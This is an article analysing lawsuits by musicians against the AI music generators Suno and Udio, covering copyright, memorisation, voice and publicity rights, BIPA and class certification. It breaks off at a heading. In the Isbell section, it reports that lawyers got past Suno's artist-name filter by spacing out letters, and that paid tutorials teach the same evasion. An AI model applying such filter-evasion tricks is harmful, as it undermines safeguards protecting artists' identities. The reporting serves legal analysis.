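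Actual copying is often hard to prove in a music case, because songwriters can rarely show that a rival heard their song. It should be easier here, given what Suno has admitted about its training data. For this part of the test, Saylor found it enough to allege that Suno copied Justice's songs for training.

Substantial similarity will be much harder to prove. Nobody owns a genre, a common chord sequence or the idea of a song about driving a truck. If Suno generates a country song about a lonely trucker with a new tune and new words, Justice has no copyright claim over it, even though it could appeal to his fans. He probably does have a claim if the chorus uses his tune and most of his words, even if the singer and title are different.

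### Why the composition matters more than the recording

Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds in the recording. It doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. The copyright in a composition has no such limit, so a soundalike can infringe the copyright in the melody and words without infringing the copyright in the recording.

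| What the generated song contains | Recording copyright | Composition copyright |
|---|---|---|
| A passage of the original audio | Can infringe | Can infringe |
| The same melody or words in new sounds | Does not infringe | Can infringe |
| Only a similar style or voice | Does not infringe | Does not infringe |

Suno (2025) relied on this limit in its motion of 18 August 2025 against Justice's original complaint, which listed only recordings. It also denied that its songs contain "anything like a 'sample'" from the training data. Five weeks later, Justice's lawyers largely fixed the problem with the complaint by adding his compositions.

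Section 114(b) gives independent musicians an advantage over record companies. A label that owns only the recording can't object to a re-creation, but a musician who also wrote the song can. A musician who mainly records covers would not have this advantage. In its supporting brief, Suno cited the claim about generated songs as the difference between Justice's case and the labels' suit.

How Section 114(b) applies to AI is less clear than the table suggests. A music generator produces a new sequence of numbers and converts it into sound, rather than pasting together pieces of stored audio, so Suno can argue that its output consists entirely of new sounds. But an MP3 player also rebuilds a song from a shortened numerical description, and nobody would call the result a new performance. If a model produced a nearly exact copy of a recording, a judge might well treat it as the original sounds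 in another form. Suno could answer that an MP3 file describes one recording, while its model learned from millions.

Saylor's order does not mention Section 114(b), so he has not yet decided how it applies to the generated songs. The section doesn't protect either company's training copies, because those were copies of the actual recordings.

### Why Justice's claim survived against Suno but not Udio

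Judge Hellerstein ruled on the Udio claim first. On 21 May 2026 he dismissed it because the complaint lacked specific allegations about the generated songs, and gave Justice 30 days to add them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026).

The complaint against Suno had a similar weakness. Justice's lawyers alleged that some Suno songs were "verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions" of the plaintiffs' music, but did not name any. They listed about 100 Suno songs that copied or closely resembled other people's songs. They also cited remarks by Suno's chief executive, which they took to mean that the model could already replicate real artists' vocals and songs. On 20 August, Saylor found it plausible that a model able to reproduce other people's songs had also reproduced Justice's.

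Suno argued that a complaint must identify the infringing song. Saylor agreed that the simplest approach is to attach both works so that the judge can compare them, but he found no rule requiring it. In a Pennsylvania case about software, for instance, the judge had accepted similar menu screens as indirect evidence that the underlying code was similar.

Suno also cited rulings against authors and artists in earlier AI cases. In a 2023 decision in *Kadrey v. Meta*, before the fair use ruling, the judge rejected the theory that all of Llama's output was an infringing derivative work. Loeb & Loeb's *Richard Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) explains that the plaintiffs needed to allege that Llama's output contained some portion of their books. Saylor distinguished those cases because the plaintiffs had tried to avoid the question of similarity. Justice alleges only that some of Suno's songs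 infringe.

Saylor relied most on a later ruling in one of those cases, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists sued over image generators. The judge dismissed the artists' first complaint but accepted a revised version that added comments by Stability's chief executive, academic papers on near-copies of training images, and pictures generated by typing in the artists' names. Those pictures imitated the artists' work without infringing it.

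Saylor let Justice's claim proceed on less evidence about the plaintiff's own work than the judge in *Andersen* had. The artists in *Andersen* had at least shown that the model could imitate them, whereas the 100 examples in Justice's complaint involve other people's songs.

The two rulings in Justice's cases may also conflict less than they seem to. They concern separate complaints against different companies, and a Suno song that copies a hit doesn't show what Udio's model can do. Hellerstein and Saylor may have disagreed about the evidence as well as about how much detail the law requires.

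Loeb & Loeb swap two section numbers in their summary of the Suno ruling. In the order, Section 106(1) is the reproduction claim that Suno did not challenge, and Section 106(2) is the derivative-works claim that Saylor refused to dismiss.

### What Justice would have to prove later

Saylor wrote that whether the musicians can find infringing songs after discovery is "a question for another day." At summary judgment, 100 examples involving other people's songs will no longer be enough, and Justice will need to present a Suno song for comparison with one of his own.

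Suno argued that he could look for one now, because anyone can use its website. Saylor replied in a footnote that what the tool can produce today is a separate issue from what it produced in the past. The difference could become important because Suno said in August that it would retire all its earlier models when it launched new ones, Music Business Worldwide reported. If the new models never reproduce a Justice song, that will be little evidence of whether the old ones did. His lawyers would probably want the older models, the songs those models generated and the requests that users typed.

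They could search those songs for Justice's lyrics fairly easily if Suno kept the words as text. Finding a copied melody would take more work, since audio fingerprints can miss it.

The requests matter because Suno lets users supply their own lyrics. If a fan pasted in the words to "Last of the Cowboys", finding them in the song wouldn't show that the model had memorised them. A matching melody would be better evidence, unless the user had uploaded or described it. Suno could also argue that the fan was responsible for the copying. Woulard's lawyers have prepared for that argument by accusing the companies of encouraging users to infringe, but Justice's four claims against Suno don't include that accusation.

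### The rewritten complaint against Udio

Justice's lawyers filed a new complaint against Udio on 22 June 2026, alleging that some of Udio's songs almost exactly replicate the "sound, style, and voices of real artists", according to MLex. *Udio AI Music Generation Copyright Class Action*, the law firm Hagens Berman's page about the case, also says that the songs contain verbatim or near-verbatim excerpts of existing music.

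The excerpts are a much better basis for a copyright claim. Copyright doesn't protect style, and Section 114(b) lets people imitate the sound of a recording. Using artists' voices may be unlawful for other reasons, but it doesn't by itself make a song a derivative work. The clearest answer to Hellerstein's objection would be a Udio song that copies one of Justice's, but neither MLex nor Hagens Berman mentions one.

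The lawyers also accuse Udio of "trafficking in devices" designed to unlock YouTube's files. This may be the DMCA claim they added in June. If so, it could help them even if a court decides that YouTube's cipher is only a copy control, because the ban on trafficking covers tools for breaking both access controls and copy controls. But they would have to show that Udio did more than use a tool somebody else had made.

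Udio doesn't appear to have challenged the new complaint. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's running list of developments in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* includes Udio's December 2025 motion to dismiss but no later one as of 3 December 2026, though the list may be incomplete.

Hellerstein seems never to have ruled on the rewritten claim. *Order and Opinion Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (Hellerstein, 2026), issued on 17 August, dealt only with the Tennessee claim and scheduled a conference for 16 October. He died later in August, and Judge Jeannette Vargas now has Justice's case and the labels' first case against Udio.

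A new judge usually leaves her predecessor's rulings in place, but Vargas can reconsider them before the case ends. If Udio challenges the claim about generated songs, she can consider Saylor's decision, which Hellerstein didn't have in May, but she doesn't have to follow it.

### Producer tags

A producer tag is a short audio signature, often the producer's name spoken or sung near the start of a track. Justice's *First Amended Complaint* against Suno alleges that people have documented Suno songs containing real producers' tags. It compares a tag to the signature on a painting.

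The lawyers argue that Suno infringed the right of reproduction if it reproduced the original sound of the tags, and that it made an unauthorised derivative work of the composition if it only re-created them. This is a sensible way to deal with Section 114(b), but it depends on the tag being original enough for copyright protection. Copyright generally doesn't protect names and short phrases, so a producer who simply says their name may have no composition to copy. A sung tag with its own melody would have a better chance of protection.

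Tags are more useful as evidence of training. A model could generate an ordinary drum pattern or chord sequence by chance, but it is very unlikely to generate a real producer's spoken signature that way. A tag in a generated song therefore suggests that the producer's work was in the training data. It doesn't identify which track Suno copied, because a producer may put the same tag on dozens of tracks.

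That repetition also makes tags unusual, because the model may have been trained on the same audio many times, while the rest of each song appeared only once. A reproduced tag therefore does not show that the model can reproduce the song the tag came from. Tags are also used mostly in hip-hop, so they may help the producers who have signed up more than they help Justice.

The lawyers also argued that the tags could mislead listeners into thinking a producer had worked on the song. They called this unfair competition under state law, but both judges have dismissed the claim.

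### Are models more likely to memorise hits?

Here, a model has memorised a song if it can reproduce a recognisable part of it without the user supplying that part. Models are probably much more likely to memorise hits than songs with few listeners. Similarly, language models are more likely to repeat a passage word for word if it appeared many times in the training text.

In *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It*, McBrearty (2026), a forensic musicologist who gives expert evidence in music copyright cases, argues against Saylor's ruling. He doubts that a model's ability to reproduce famous songs is strong evidence of whether it can reproduce Justice's. He points out that "Johnny B. Goode" exists online in countless covers, live versions, karaoke tracks, backing tracks and guitar lessons, in which the song goes largely the same way, whereas an independent country record may appear in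 the training data only once or twice. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits what engineers know about training.

The number of copies of a song in the training data matters here. All the streams of "Last of the Cowboys" could have come from one file, and if Suno downloaded that file once, the song's popularity would make little difference to the model. An independent song could still appear many times if the musician uploaded an official video, a lyric video and several live versions, or if fans posted their own copies. Training repeatedly on the same file would have a similar effect to training on several copies.

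The examples in the lawsuits also come from people who were looking for copies. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* describes one of the labels' prompts, which combined "buble", "sway", the year 2004 and a description of a smooth Canadian singer. The resulting song allegedly sounded like Michael Bublé. Such a detailed prompt can show that a model can imitate a hit, but not how often ordinary users get a copy.

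Justice could be right that infringing songs exist and still struggle to find one that copies his work, as a rough calculation shows. At ten songs a second, the rate reported for Udio soon after its launch, users would make about 315 million songs a year. If one in a million closely copied an existing song, there would be about 315 infringing songs a year. But if the model had trained on ten million songs and was equally likely to copy any of them, the chance of a particular song being copied in a given year would be about 1 in 30,000. The chance would be even lower for an independent song if most of the copied songs were hits.

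The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. Lawyers could get a better estimate in discovery by choosing hits and little-played songs from the training data, recording how many copies of each the company used, and giving the model the same number of similar requests for each song. Musicologists could then compare the results without knowing which songs were hits. This would test Saylor's inference directly. If the model reproduced only songs with hundreds of copies in the data, most independent musicians would have little chance of winning claims over the generated songs, though they could still sue over the training.

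### The German ruling against Suno

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for the songwriters' society GEMA, finding that Suno's model contained protected songs. It ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, in an amount yet to be set. No American court has gone that far in these cases. The judgment was not final, and Suno said it was considering an appeal.

The judges applied German copyright law to Suno's songs even though Suno is an American company. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) came out on the day of the ruling, before the full text was public. Citing first-hand reports, it said the court had apparently treated songs that people could retrieve in Germany as possible infringements there.

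According to the same reports, the court also found that Suno's training was not fair use under American law. German courts sometimes have to apply foreign law, and this one presumably did so because the training took place in the United States. Justice's lawyers can cite the finding, but it doesn't bind Saylor or Vargas, who will probably give much more weight to the American rulings on training.

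The court's findings about memorisation may be more useful to Justice, because they concern the same company and don't depend entirely on German law. In Massachusetts, Justice's lawyers could compare Suno's songs with the originals, as GEMA did in Munich. GEMA's case concerned compositions, so it resembles the stronger part of Justice's claim about generated songs.

The songs in the German case were famous, however, and McBrearty emphasises that difference. A finding that Suno memorised well-known songs supports the inference that let Justice's claim past the motion to dismiss, but it doesn't show that Suno memorised his songs.

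## Can musicians sue over their voices and names?

Some states let musicians sue over the use of their voices and names, and several groups already have. By early December 2026, no judge had decided whether any of these claims against Suno or Udio is legally sound. Illinois singers rely mainly on a state privacy law that covers voiceprints. Jason Isbell and 19 other plaintiffs accuse Suno of exploiting musicians' identities under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. The claims look strongest for singers with well-known voices. A musician whose name Suno's software doesn't recognize would probably do better with the copyright claims, unless they sing and live in Illinois.

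### Why rely on state law?

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it doesn't apply to a claim about someone's voice. If Saylor rules that Suno's training was fair use, a singer could still sue under state law. These claims also don't require registration with the Copyright Office.

The rights to a performer's voice and name also belong to the performer, even if a label owns the recording. Isbell's *Class Action Complaint* cites Suno's own licensing deals to make this point. When Warner settled with Suno, it said artists could choose whether to allow the use of their names, likenesses and voices in AI songs. That choice would make little sense if the licence for the recordings already covered those uses.

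Independent musicians who own their recordings need this argument less, because no label can license their music for them. But it could help those whose distributors have made deals with Suno.

### What Illinois requires

BIPA, Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, covers voiceprints, fingerprints and face scans. Woulard and his fellow musicians have made voiceprint claims against Google as well as Suno and Udio, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*.

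Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and must get the person's written consent. The company also needs a public policy on when it deletes the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the voiceprint. Suno and Udio did not get written consent from every singer on the open internet, so the dispute is mostly about whether they collected voiceprints.

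Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a singer can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation. This makes BIPA especially attractive to musicians who earn little and would struggle to prove a loss.

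In 2023 the same court held that the hamburger chain White Castle violated the law each time an employee scanned a finger, and the company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can generally recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. Isbell's lawyers argue that training each new Suno model was a further violation. Even if they are right, the 2024 change would probably limit each singer to one award, unless Suno changed its method.

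### Does training on a singing voice collect a voiceprint?

BIPA doesn't define "voiceprint". Courts generally treat it as a set of measurements that can identify the speaker, as distinct from an ordinary recording. Saving an MP3 of a song therefore doesn't create a voiceprint, but analysing the singer's voice might. In 2022 a federal judge in Chicago let a customer sue McDonald's over a drive-through ordering system that allegedly measured features of his voice.

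Isbell's lawyers describe how Suno could have made voiceprints, though they acknowledge that its exact design isn't public. They believe Suno compresses recordings into numbers with a program called a neural codec, and that these numbers capture a singer's pitch, breath, timing and vocal tract resonances. They allege that Suno then linked these numbers to the singer's name. The lawyers compare this to a bank that stores a customer's voiceprint and uses it to check who is calling.

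The comparison has a weakness, because a bank's system is designed to discard the words and background noise and keep what stays the same from one call to the next, while a codec is designed to keep everything, including the drums. An MP3 also contains enough information for a fan to recognise the singer, but it isn't normally considered a voiceprint.

Whether Suno trained its model with artists' names is therefore crucial. Suno has said that it deliberately doesn't use artist names as a category of training metadata, the descriptive information attached to each recording. Isbell's lawyers allege that it did pair names with recordings, but only "on information and belief", which means they don't yet have direct proof. In discovery, they could look at the labels in Suno's training data. Engineers could also test whether Suno's stored numbers can be used to match a new recording to the right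 singer.

That test could decide the claim. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit heard a BIPA case about "face signatures", strings of numbers that Facebook computed from photographs. It ruled for Meta because the signatures couldn't identify the man who sued. The decision doesn't bind judges in Illinois or Massachusetts, but Suno will probably cite it.

Isbell's lawyers also point to a consent form on Suno's website, which requires users who upload their own voices to agree to the processing of "voice-related data that may be considered biometric information". This suggests that Suno knew about laws like BIPA. But copying a user's voice so that the user can reuse it is much closer to making a voiceprint than training on millions of mixed recordings.

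Even if Suno made voiceprints, BIPA may not apply, because it covers only cases where the relevant events happened primarily and substantially in Illinois. Isbell's lawyers say they did, because Illinois singers live there and recorded much of their music there. But they also write in the complaint that Suno directed all the conduct from its Massachusetts headquarters and carried out much of it there. Woulard's lawyers have the same problem in their claims against Suno and against Udio, which is based in New York.

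### Isbell v. Suno

Isbell sued Suno in Massachusetts on 31 August 2026, together with David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the Texas blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. Their main claims concern the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. They make no copyright claim, and they say members of their class can still bring one, so someone who has signed up for the Justice cases could also belong to Isbell's class.

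The requirements vary by state. In Illinois, the musicians must show that Suno used their identity for a commercial purpose without written consent. Identity includes a person's name, voice and anything else an ordinary listener would recognise them by. Florida is stricter and requires that the use directly promote something.

The lawyers got their main evidence by typing musicians' names into Suno, usually with no other instructions. The table gives some of their results, the first from Sisario's *Musicians sue AI music company Suno for imitating their voices* and the rest from the complaint.

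| What the lawyers typed | What Suno allegedly produced |
|---|---|
| Jason Isbell | "Paper Bell", an Americana song with clean male vocals and a country twang |
| Guy Forsyth | A blues-rock song called "Guy Forsyth" |
| Ed Calle | Two Latin jazz songs, with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees |
| Lonnie Rashid Lynn (the rapper Common's real name) | Thoughtful hip-hop over soul music, with the lyric "Three names, one man" |
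| m i c h a e l j a c k s o n | Two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a photo of a white glove |

Suno's filter blocked some famous names, but the lawyers often got past it by putting spaces between the letters. They also typed in "The Chicks", saved the vocals from the resulting song as a reusable voice, and had that voice sing Ford and Popeyes slogans. An advertiser could do the same without hiring the band, which is close to the kind of harm publicity law has traditionally covered.

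The complaint also describes online tutorials that teach people to get around the filter. Suno allegedly pays some of the tutorials' creators a commission on new subscriptions. If Isbell can show that Suno knew about these tutorials and encouraged them, he will have better evidence of commercial use than the prompt tests provide.

### What do the prompt tests show?

They show that some part of Suno's system recognises many musicians' names, but not that the part that makes the music has stored those musicians' voices.

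Suno says its software converts names into general descriptions. For example, "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026). A language model could do this using only what people have written about the band. It could also learn about Michael Jackson's glove and moonwalk from an encyclopedia, but not from his records.

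The tests in which the voice itself sounds familiar are more persuasive. The lawyers say that Suno imitated Buddy Guy's voice when they entered his name, and Tom Waits's growl when they entered his with spaces between the letters. To check this, they could play listeners one set of songs generated from a singer's name and another from a matching description of the genre, without telling them which was which. If listeners recognised the singer only in the first set, Suno's explanation would be hard to believe.

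Suno's public statements about names have also been confusing. Sisario reports that its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote in August that Suno had "never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted works". But mad.tv's Filipino-language article *Suno, huli ka! Pinalaki pa ng publishers ni Eminem ang demanda* reports that Suno admitted in a 20 October court filing that users had been able to enter artists' names since January 2026. Suno presumably means that the name never reaches the model that makes the music. Isbell's lawyers would answer that Suno still uses the name to sell a product.

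### The new complaint and the judge's order

Sixteen more plaintiffs joined the case on 24 November. They include The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig, Phil Elverum of Mount Eerie, and the widows of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore.

Suno had objected that the first four plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where none of them lived. Those four came from Tennessee, Georgia, Texas and Florida, so the BIPA claim had no plaintiff from Illinois. The new plaintiffs live in the other ten states, including Illinois, according to MusicRadar's *Jason Isbell's Suno class action gathers pace*.

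The new complaint also covers v6, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The lawyers entered the name of Franz Nicolay, who plays accordion and piano with The Hold Steady, and got accordion-led folk-punk. When they typed Willie Colón's name without its accent, Suno produced salsa with trombones and in several cases put his name in the lyrics with the accent. So v6 apparently still responds to musicians' names. The system could have learned the accent from text too, so it is weak evidence of whose recordings Suno used.

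On 25 November Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. Houghton reports that she did so in light of the new complaint, although his headline makes the ruling sound like a win for the musicians. An amended complaint replaces the original, so a motion to dismiss the original usually becomes pointless. The reported reason doesn't suggest that Kelley considered and rejected Suno's arguments. Suno can make most of them again, and under the usual federal rule it has until about 8 December to respond unless the court extends the deadline.

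### Suno's defence

Suno's next arguments will probably resemble those in its motion of 3 November. According to Adlin (2026), in *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles*, the motion mainly argues that nobody owns a style. Suno says people use artists' names as shorthand for a genre. It compares a prompt to a studio producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argues that the First Amendment protects this.

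Isbell's lawyers object that on Suno, a musician's name leads people to a substitute for the musician's work. They accept that a streaming service may use the name to help people find the work itself, and they agree that nobody owns Americana or the blues.

Isbell's lawyers rely on a 1992 case in which Samsung advertised its products with a robot in a blonde wig and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The Ninth Circuit let the show's hostess, Vanna White, sue, even though the advertisement didn't name her and nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. The ruling helps Isbell because he doesn't have to prove that Suno's imitations are perfect. But Samsung itself chose to evoke White, whereas Suno's users choose which names to type.

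Suno's argument about style seems strongest against the instrumentalists and composers, because a musical style isn't part of a person the way a singer's voice is. The musicians' lawyers claim that a saxophonist's tone can identify him just as a voice can. That may be true for some players, but a description like "Latin jazz" could apply to thousands of people.

### The Elvis Presley lawsuit

Another case may test Tennessee's law first. On 6 November, Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno in California under the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that protects artists' voices from AI cloning. Damages could exceed $50 million, according to the L.A. Times article *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue Suno, testing the ELVIS Act* (2026). The rights holders say Suno generated vocals in Presley's voice when they gave it a lyric that spelled out his name.

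Fox Rothschild's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) points out that it isn't clear whether the ELVIS Act covers a program that makes all kinds of music. The rights holders allege that Suno's primary purpose is to produce the voices of particular people. This seems hard to prove, since most people who ask for a birthday song presumably don't care whose voice it resembles. Whether the Act covers Suno could matter to Justice, a Tennessee resident who has not made a claim over his voice against the company.

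### Does federal copyright law override these claims?

Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, a state claim if the claim both concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's. Suno argues that Isbell's claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime" protecting styles that Congress chose to leave free for anyone to use.

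The best precedent for the musicians is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Bette Midler refused to sing in a car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit let Midler sue because a voice is more personal than any work of authorship and copyright doesn't protect it. Tom Waits won a similar case over a snack advertisement in 1992. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, likewise held in *Toney v. L'Oréal* (2005) that copyright law didn't override a model's claim over the use of her photograph on hair products.

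A California judge has applied *Midler* to AI. The radio host David Greene accused Google of imitating his voice in NotebookLM, which generates podcasts. The judge found that copyright law did not preempt his claims because they concerned the voice the product generated rather than the recordings used to develop it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). But the judge was deciding only whether the case belonged in state or federal court, under rules that favoured Greene, and did not rule on whether his claims were otherwise valid.

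In New York, Judge Oetken ruled on two voice actors' claims against Lovo, a company that allegedly sold AI clones of their voices (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let their publicity claims proceed but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims (Loeb & Loeb, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, 2025). Their case is simpler than Isbell's because Lovo allegedly cloned two specific people whom its employees had hired.

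Suno's best precedents involve actual recordings. In the Ninth Circuit, a singer generally can't use publicity law against someone who licenses an existing recording of her voice, as *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented* (2026) describes. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) ruled against the rapper 50 Cent, who had sued Rick Ross for rapping over a sample of "In Da Club" and putting 50 Cent's name in the track title. The judges thought he was really trying to control the use of the song. In *Melendez v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc* (2022), the same court rejected a radio personality's claim over rebroadcasts of old shows.

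Under these cases, Suno's defense against copyright claims could weaken its defense against voice claims. Suno says that its songs contain nothing like a sample. If all the sounds are new, a song that resembles Isbell's voice looks more like the imitation in *Midler* than the sample in the 50 Cent case.

Isbell's lawyers also claim that Suno violated musicians' rights simply by extracting their identities during training, whatever its songs sound like. This claim is more vulnerable to preemption because Suno extracted those identities by copying recordings, which copyright law already covers. The BIPA claim also concerns training, but there is a stronger argument against preempting it, because BIPA requires consent to measure a person's voice and copyright law gives nobody the right to refuse such measurement.

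The outcome could depend on where each case is heard. Woulard's case against Udio is now in New York, where the judge must follow the 50 Cent decision. His case against Suno was still in Illinois when last reported, and judges there must follow *Toney*. Kelley, in Massachusetts, doesn't have to follow either decision. Saylor avoided the question in Justice's case, dismissing the Tennessee claim because Justice's lawyers had not answered Suno's preemption argument, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*.

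### Can a little-known musician use these claims?

Isbell's lawyers say Suno cannot defend itself by arguing that a musician is little known. They define most of their proposed groups as musicians whose names Suno has accepted as prompts, and argue that if a name works as a prompt, it must be valuable enough for Suno to use.

But Suno can accept a name without recognising it. If an unknown singer called Rosa Delgado typed in her name and got a Latin ballad, the software might only be reacting to a Spanish-sounding name. She could check by trying several invented Spanish names. If they all produced Latin ballads, her result wouldn't show whether Suno had used her identity. Forsyth's result is encouraging because he isn't widely known, but he has had a long career and people have written about him online.

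Some of the laws also favour famous people. *Midler* protects a distinctive, widely known voice. Isbell's lawyers acknowledge that Ohio, Texas and Tennessee's common law protect an identity only if it already has commercial value. They list Pennsylvania among the states without this requirement, but the Pennsylvania statute they quote protects a person "whose name or likeness has commercial value".

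BIPA has no such requirement. A singer with 50 listeners has the same right to refuse a voiceprint as Buddy Guy, whether or not typing in the singer's name produces anything recognisable. The singer would still have to show that Suno or Udio had their recordings and took identifying measurements from them. BIPA doesn't help most independent musicians outside Illinois or anyone who doesn't sing.

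## Can one class represent thousands of independent musicians?

One class could probably represent musicians who registered their songs and whose recordings appear in Suno's or Udio's training data. It probably couldn't represent everyone who has signed up, because many musicians never registered and somebody would have to check who owns each song. By early December 2026 neither court had certified a class, and nobody had reported Justice asking for one. The most useful precedent is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the judge certified a class of copyright owners in July 2025, but only for books on a carefully checked list.

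### Who would be in Justice's classes

In the *First Amended Complaint*, Justice's lawyers propose four nationwide classes against Suno and a subclass for Tennessee:

| Proposed group | Who would belong | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Works Class | Owners of US-registered recordings or compositions that Suno used and that were "made available on internet-based streaming services since January 1, 2021" | Money |
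| Registered Works (Injunctive) Class | The same people | An order to stop using the songs |
| DMCA Class | Owners of recordings or compositions that Suno took from protected platforms by circumvention "since January 1, 2021" | Money |
| DMCA (Injunctive) Class | The same people | An order to stop the circumvention and delete the songs |
| Tennessee Resident Artist Subclass | Tennessee residents whose names, voices, producer tags or other identifying features Suno used "since January 1, 2021" | Money under state law |

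The 2021 date means different things in the two main classes. In the Registered Works Class, it refers to when a song was on a streaming service, so a 2015 song still on Spotify should qualify. In the DMCA Class, it refers to when Suno took the song. This limit excludes very little, because Suno released its first music generator after 2021.

None of the class definitions contains the word "independent". Universal and Sony own registered recordings that they say Suno used, so the Registered Works Class, as written, would include them. The lawyers exclude only Suno's people and affiliates, the judges and their families and staff, and anyone whose claim is too old. Elsewhere in the complaint, they describe class members as independent artists and companies that such artists own or control, so they presumably meant to leave out the major labels. They have reserved the right to change the definitions,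 and a judge would probably insist that they do. They would then have to decide how to treat, for example, a singer who owns her recordings but has licensed them to a major label for ten years.

Hagens Berman describes the class in the current Udio case in similar terms, with the same 2021 date but no mention of registration.

### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests for certifying a class. Justice will need evidence to pass them, whereas plausible allegations were enough to survive the motions to dismiss. Four tests apply to every class:

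- **Numerosity.** The group must be too large for everyone to join the lawsuit individually. Judges often accept about 40 people. Justice's lawyers estimate thousands, and when Hagens Berman joined the cases, its managing partner spoke of "millions of independent artists". Suno is unlikely to win on this point.
- **Commonality.** The members must share a question whose answer would help to decide all their claims. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes a June 2026 case in which a Massachusetts federal judge refused to certify a class of Liberty Mutual employees. They said the company had misled them about retirement benefits, but the claims depended on what its representatives had told each person. Justice should do better, because Suno seems to have collected everybody's songs in much the same way.
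- **Typicality.** Justice's own claims must resemble those of the other members. On the basic copying they do, but he will have to show that Suno had his songs. Otherwise he wouldn't belong to the class he wants to represent.
- **Adequacy.** Justice and his lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly and competently. Suno may bring up the lawyers' mistake over the Tennessee claim, though Hagens Berman's experience should largely answer any doubts about competence. Conflicts between registered and unregistered musicians are a bigger worry.

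A class that wants money normally has to pass two more tests. One is **superiority**, which requires a class action to be a better way to resolve the dispute than separate lawsuits. Justice has a strong argument on this test, since few independent musicians could afford to sue Suno over a handful of songs. But the judge also has to consider whether the class action would be manageable.

Hellerstein's refusal to let Sony add some 30,000 recordings to its case against Udio suggests that judges worry about the size of a case. He wrote that the change "would expand this action dramatically" and delay the main legal questions, as Todd reported in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs* (2026). In Massachusetts, Saylor told the labels that their extra recordings belonged in a parallel case, according to PayAuthors. But Sony made its request near the end of document discovery, while Justice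 has proposed a large class from the start.

**Predominance** requires that the questions class members share outweigh the ones that differ from person to person. This will probably be the hardest test for Justice.

The injunctive classes don't have to pass the predominance or superiority tests. A judge can certify a class seeking only a court order if the company treated the whole group alike. Greenberg Traurig notes that a federal appeals court in Washington recently reaffirmed that such a class needs only one member with standing. Justice could therefore win certification of a class seeking deletion of the songs even if the judge refuses to certify one for damages. Members of the deletion class would receive no money through it and would have no automatic right to leave.

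### Shared questions and individual ones

How well Justice does on predominance depends on the claim:

| Claim | Questions with one answer for everyone | Questions about each musician |
|---|---|---|
| Copying songs for training | What did Suno copy? Was the training fair use? Did Suno act wilfully? | Who owns the song? Is it registered? Was it in the training data? Did anyone license it to Suno? |
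| Getting around YouTube's cipher | Is the cipher an access control? How did Suno's software get past it? | Did the cipher protect this song? Did Suno take the song from YouTube? |
| Generating infringing songs | Can the model reproduce songs it trained on? | Does a particular Suno song copy this musician's work? |

The claim about generated songs looks almost impossible to certify for the whole class. Even if Suno's generated songs copied a hundred existing songs, thousands of other musicians would have no infringing song to sue over. The plaintiffs' lawyers list whether Suno's songs are similar to class members' works as a common question, but a judge or jury would have to compare the songs one pair at a time.

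The training claim is more promising. Suno could argue that even fair use differs from musician to musician, because a composer of background music may lose far more work to AI than a wedding singer. Justice would answer that market dilution concerns a whole market, which economists can study without examining every musician's accounts. His argument seems better, since Suno defends its training as a single process and hasn't justified its use of each song separately.

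Ownership will cause more trouble. Three friends may have written a song together without agreeing on shares. A rapper may have recorded over a beat bought online, leaving the producer with part of the rights. Some musicians may also have licensed their work to Suno. Music Business Worldwide reports that BMG made a deal with Suno in August 2026 that settles Suno's past use of BMG's catalogue and lets BMG's artists and songwriters opt in. Suno may also argue that musicians who uploaded their own songs to its service accepted terms allowing it to use those songs. Such terms often require private arbitration too.

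Greenberg Traurig reports that the Tenth Circuit, an appeals court based in Denver, will accept a class defined by clear, objective criteria even if identifying its members requires going through many records. The Second Circuit, which binds the New York judge, takes a similar view.

The First Circuit, whose decisions bind Saylor, has been stricter about including people who suffered no harm. In 2018 it rejected a class of buyers of the bowel medicine Asacol, about 10% of whom had probably lost nothing. The trial judge had planned to remove them later through a claims process, but the appeals court held that the drug companies had a right to challenge each person's claim. Suno could use that decision against a class containing many musicians whose songs it never copied. Justice's best answer would be to search the training data first and propose a class made up of the owners of the songs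 he finds.

### How the list worked in *Bartz*

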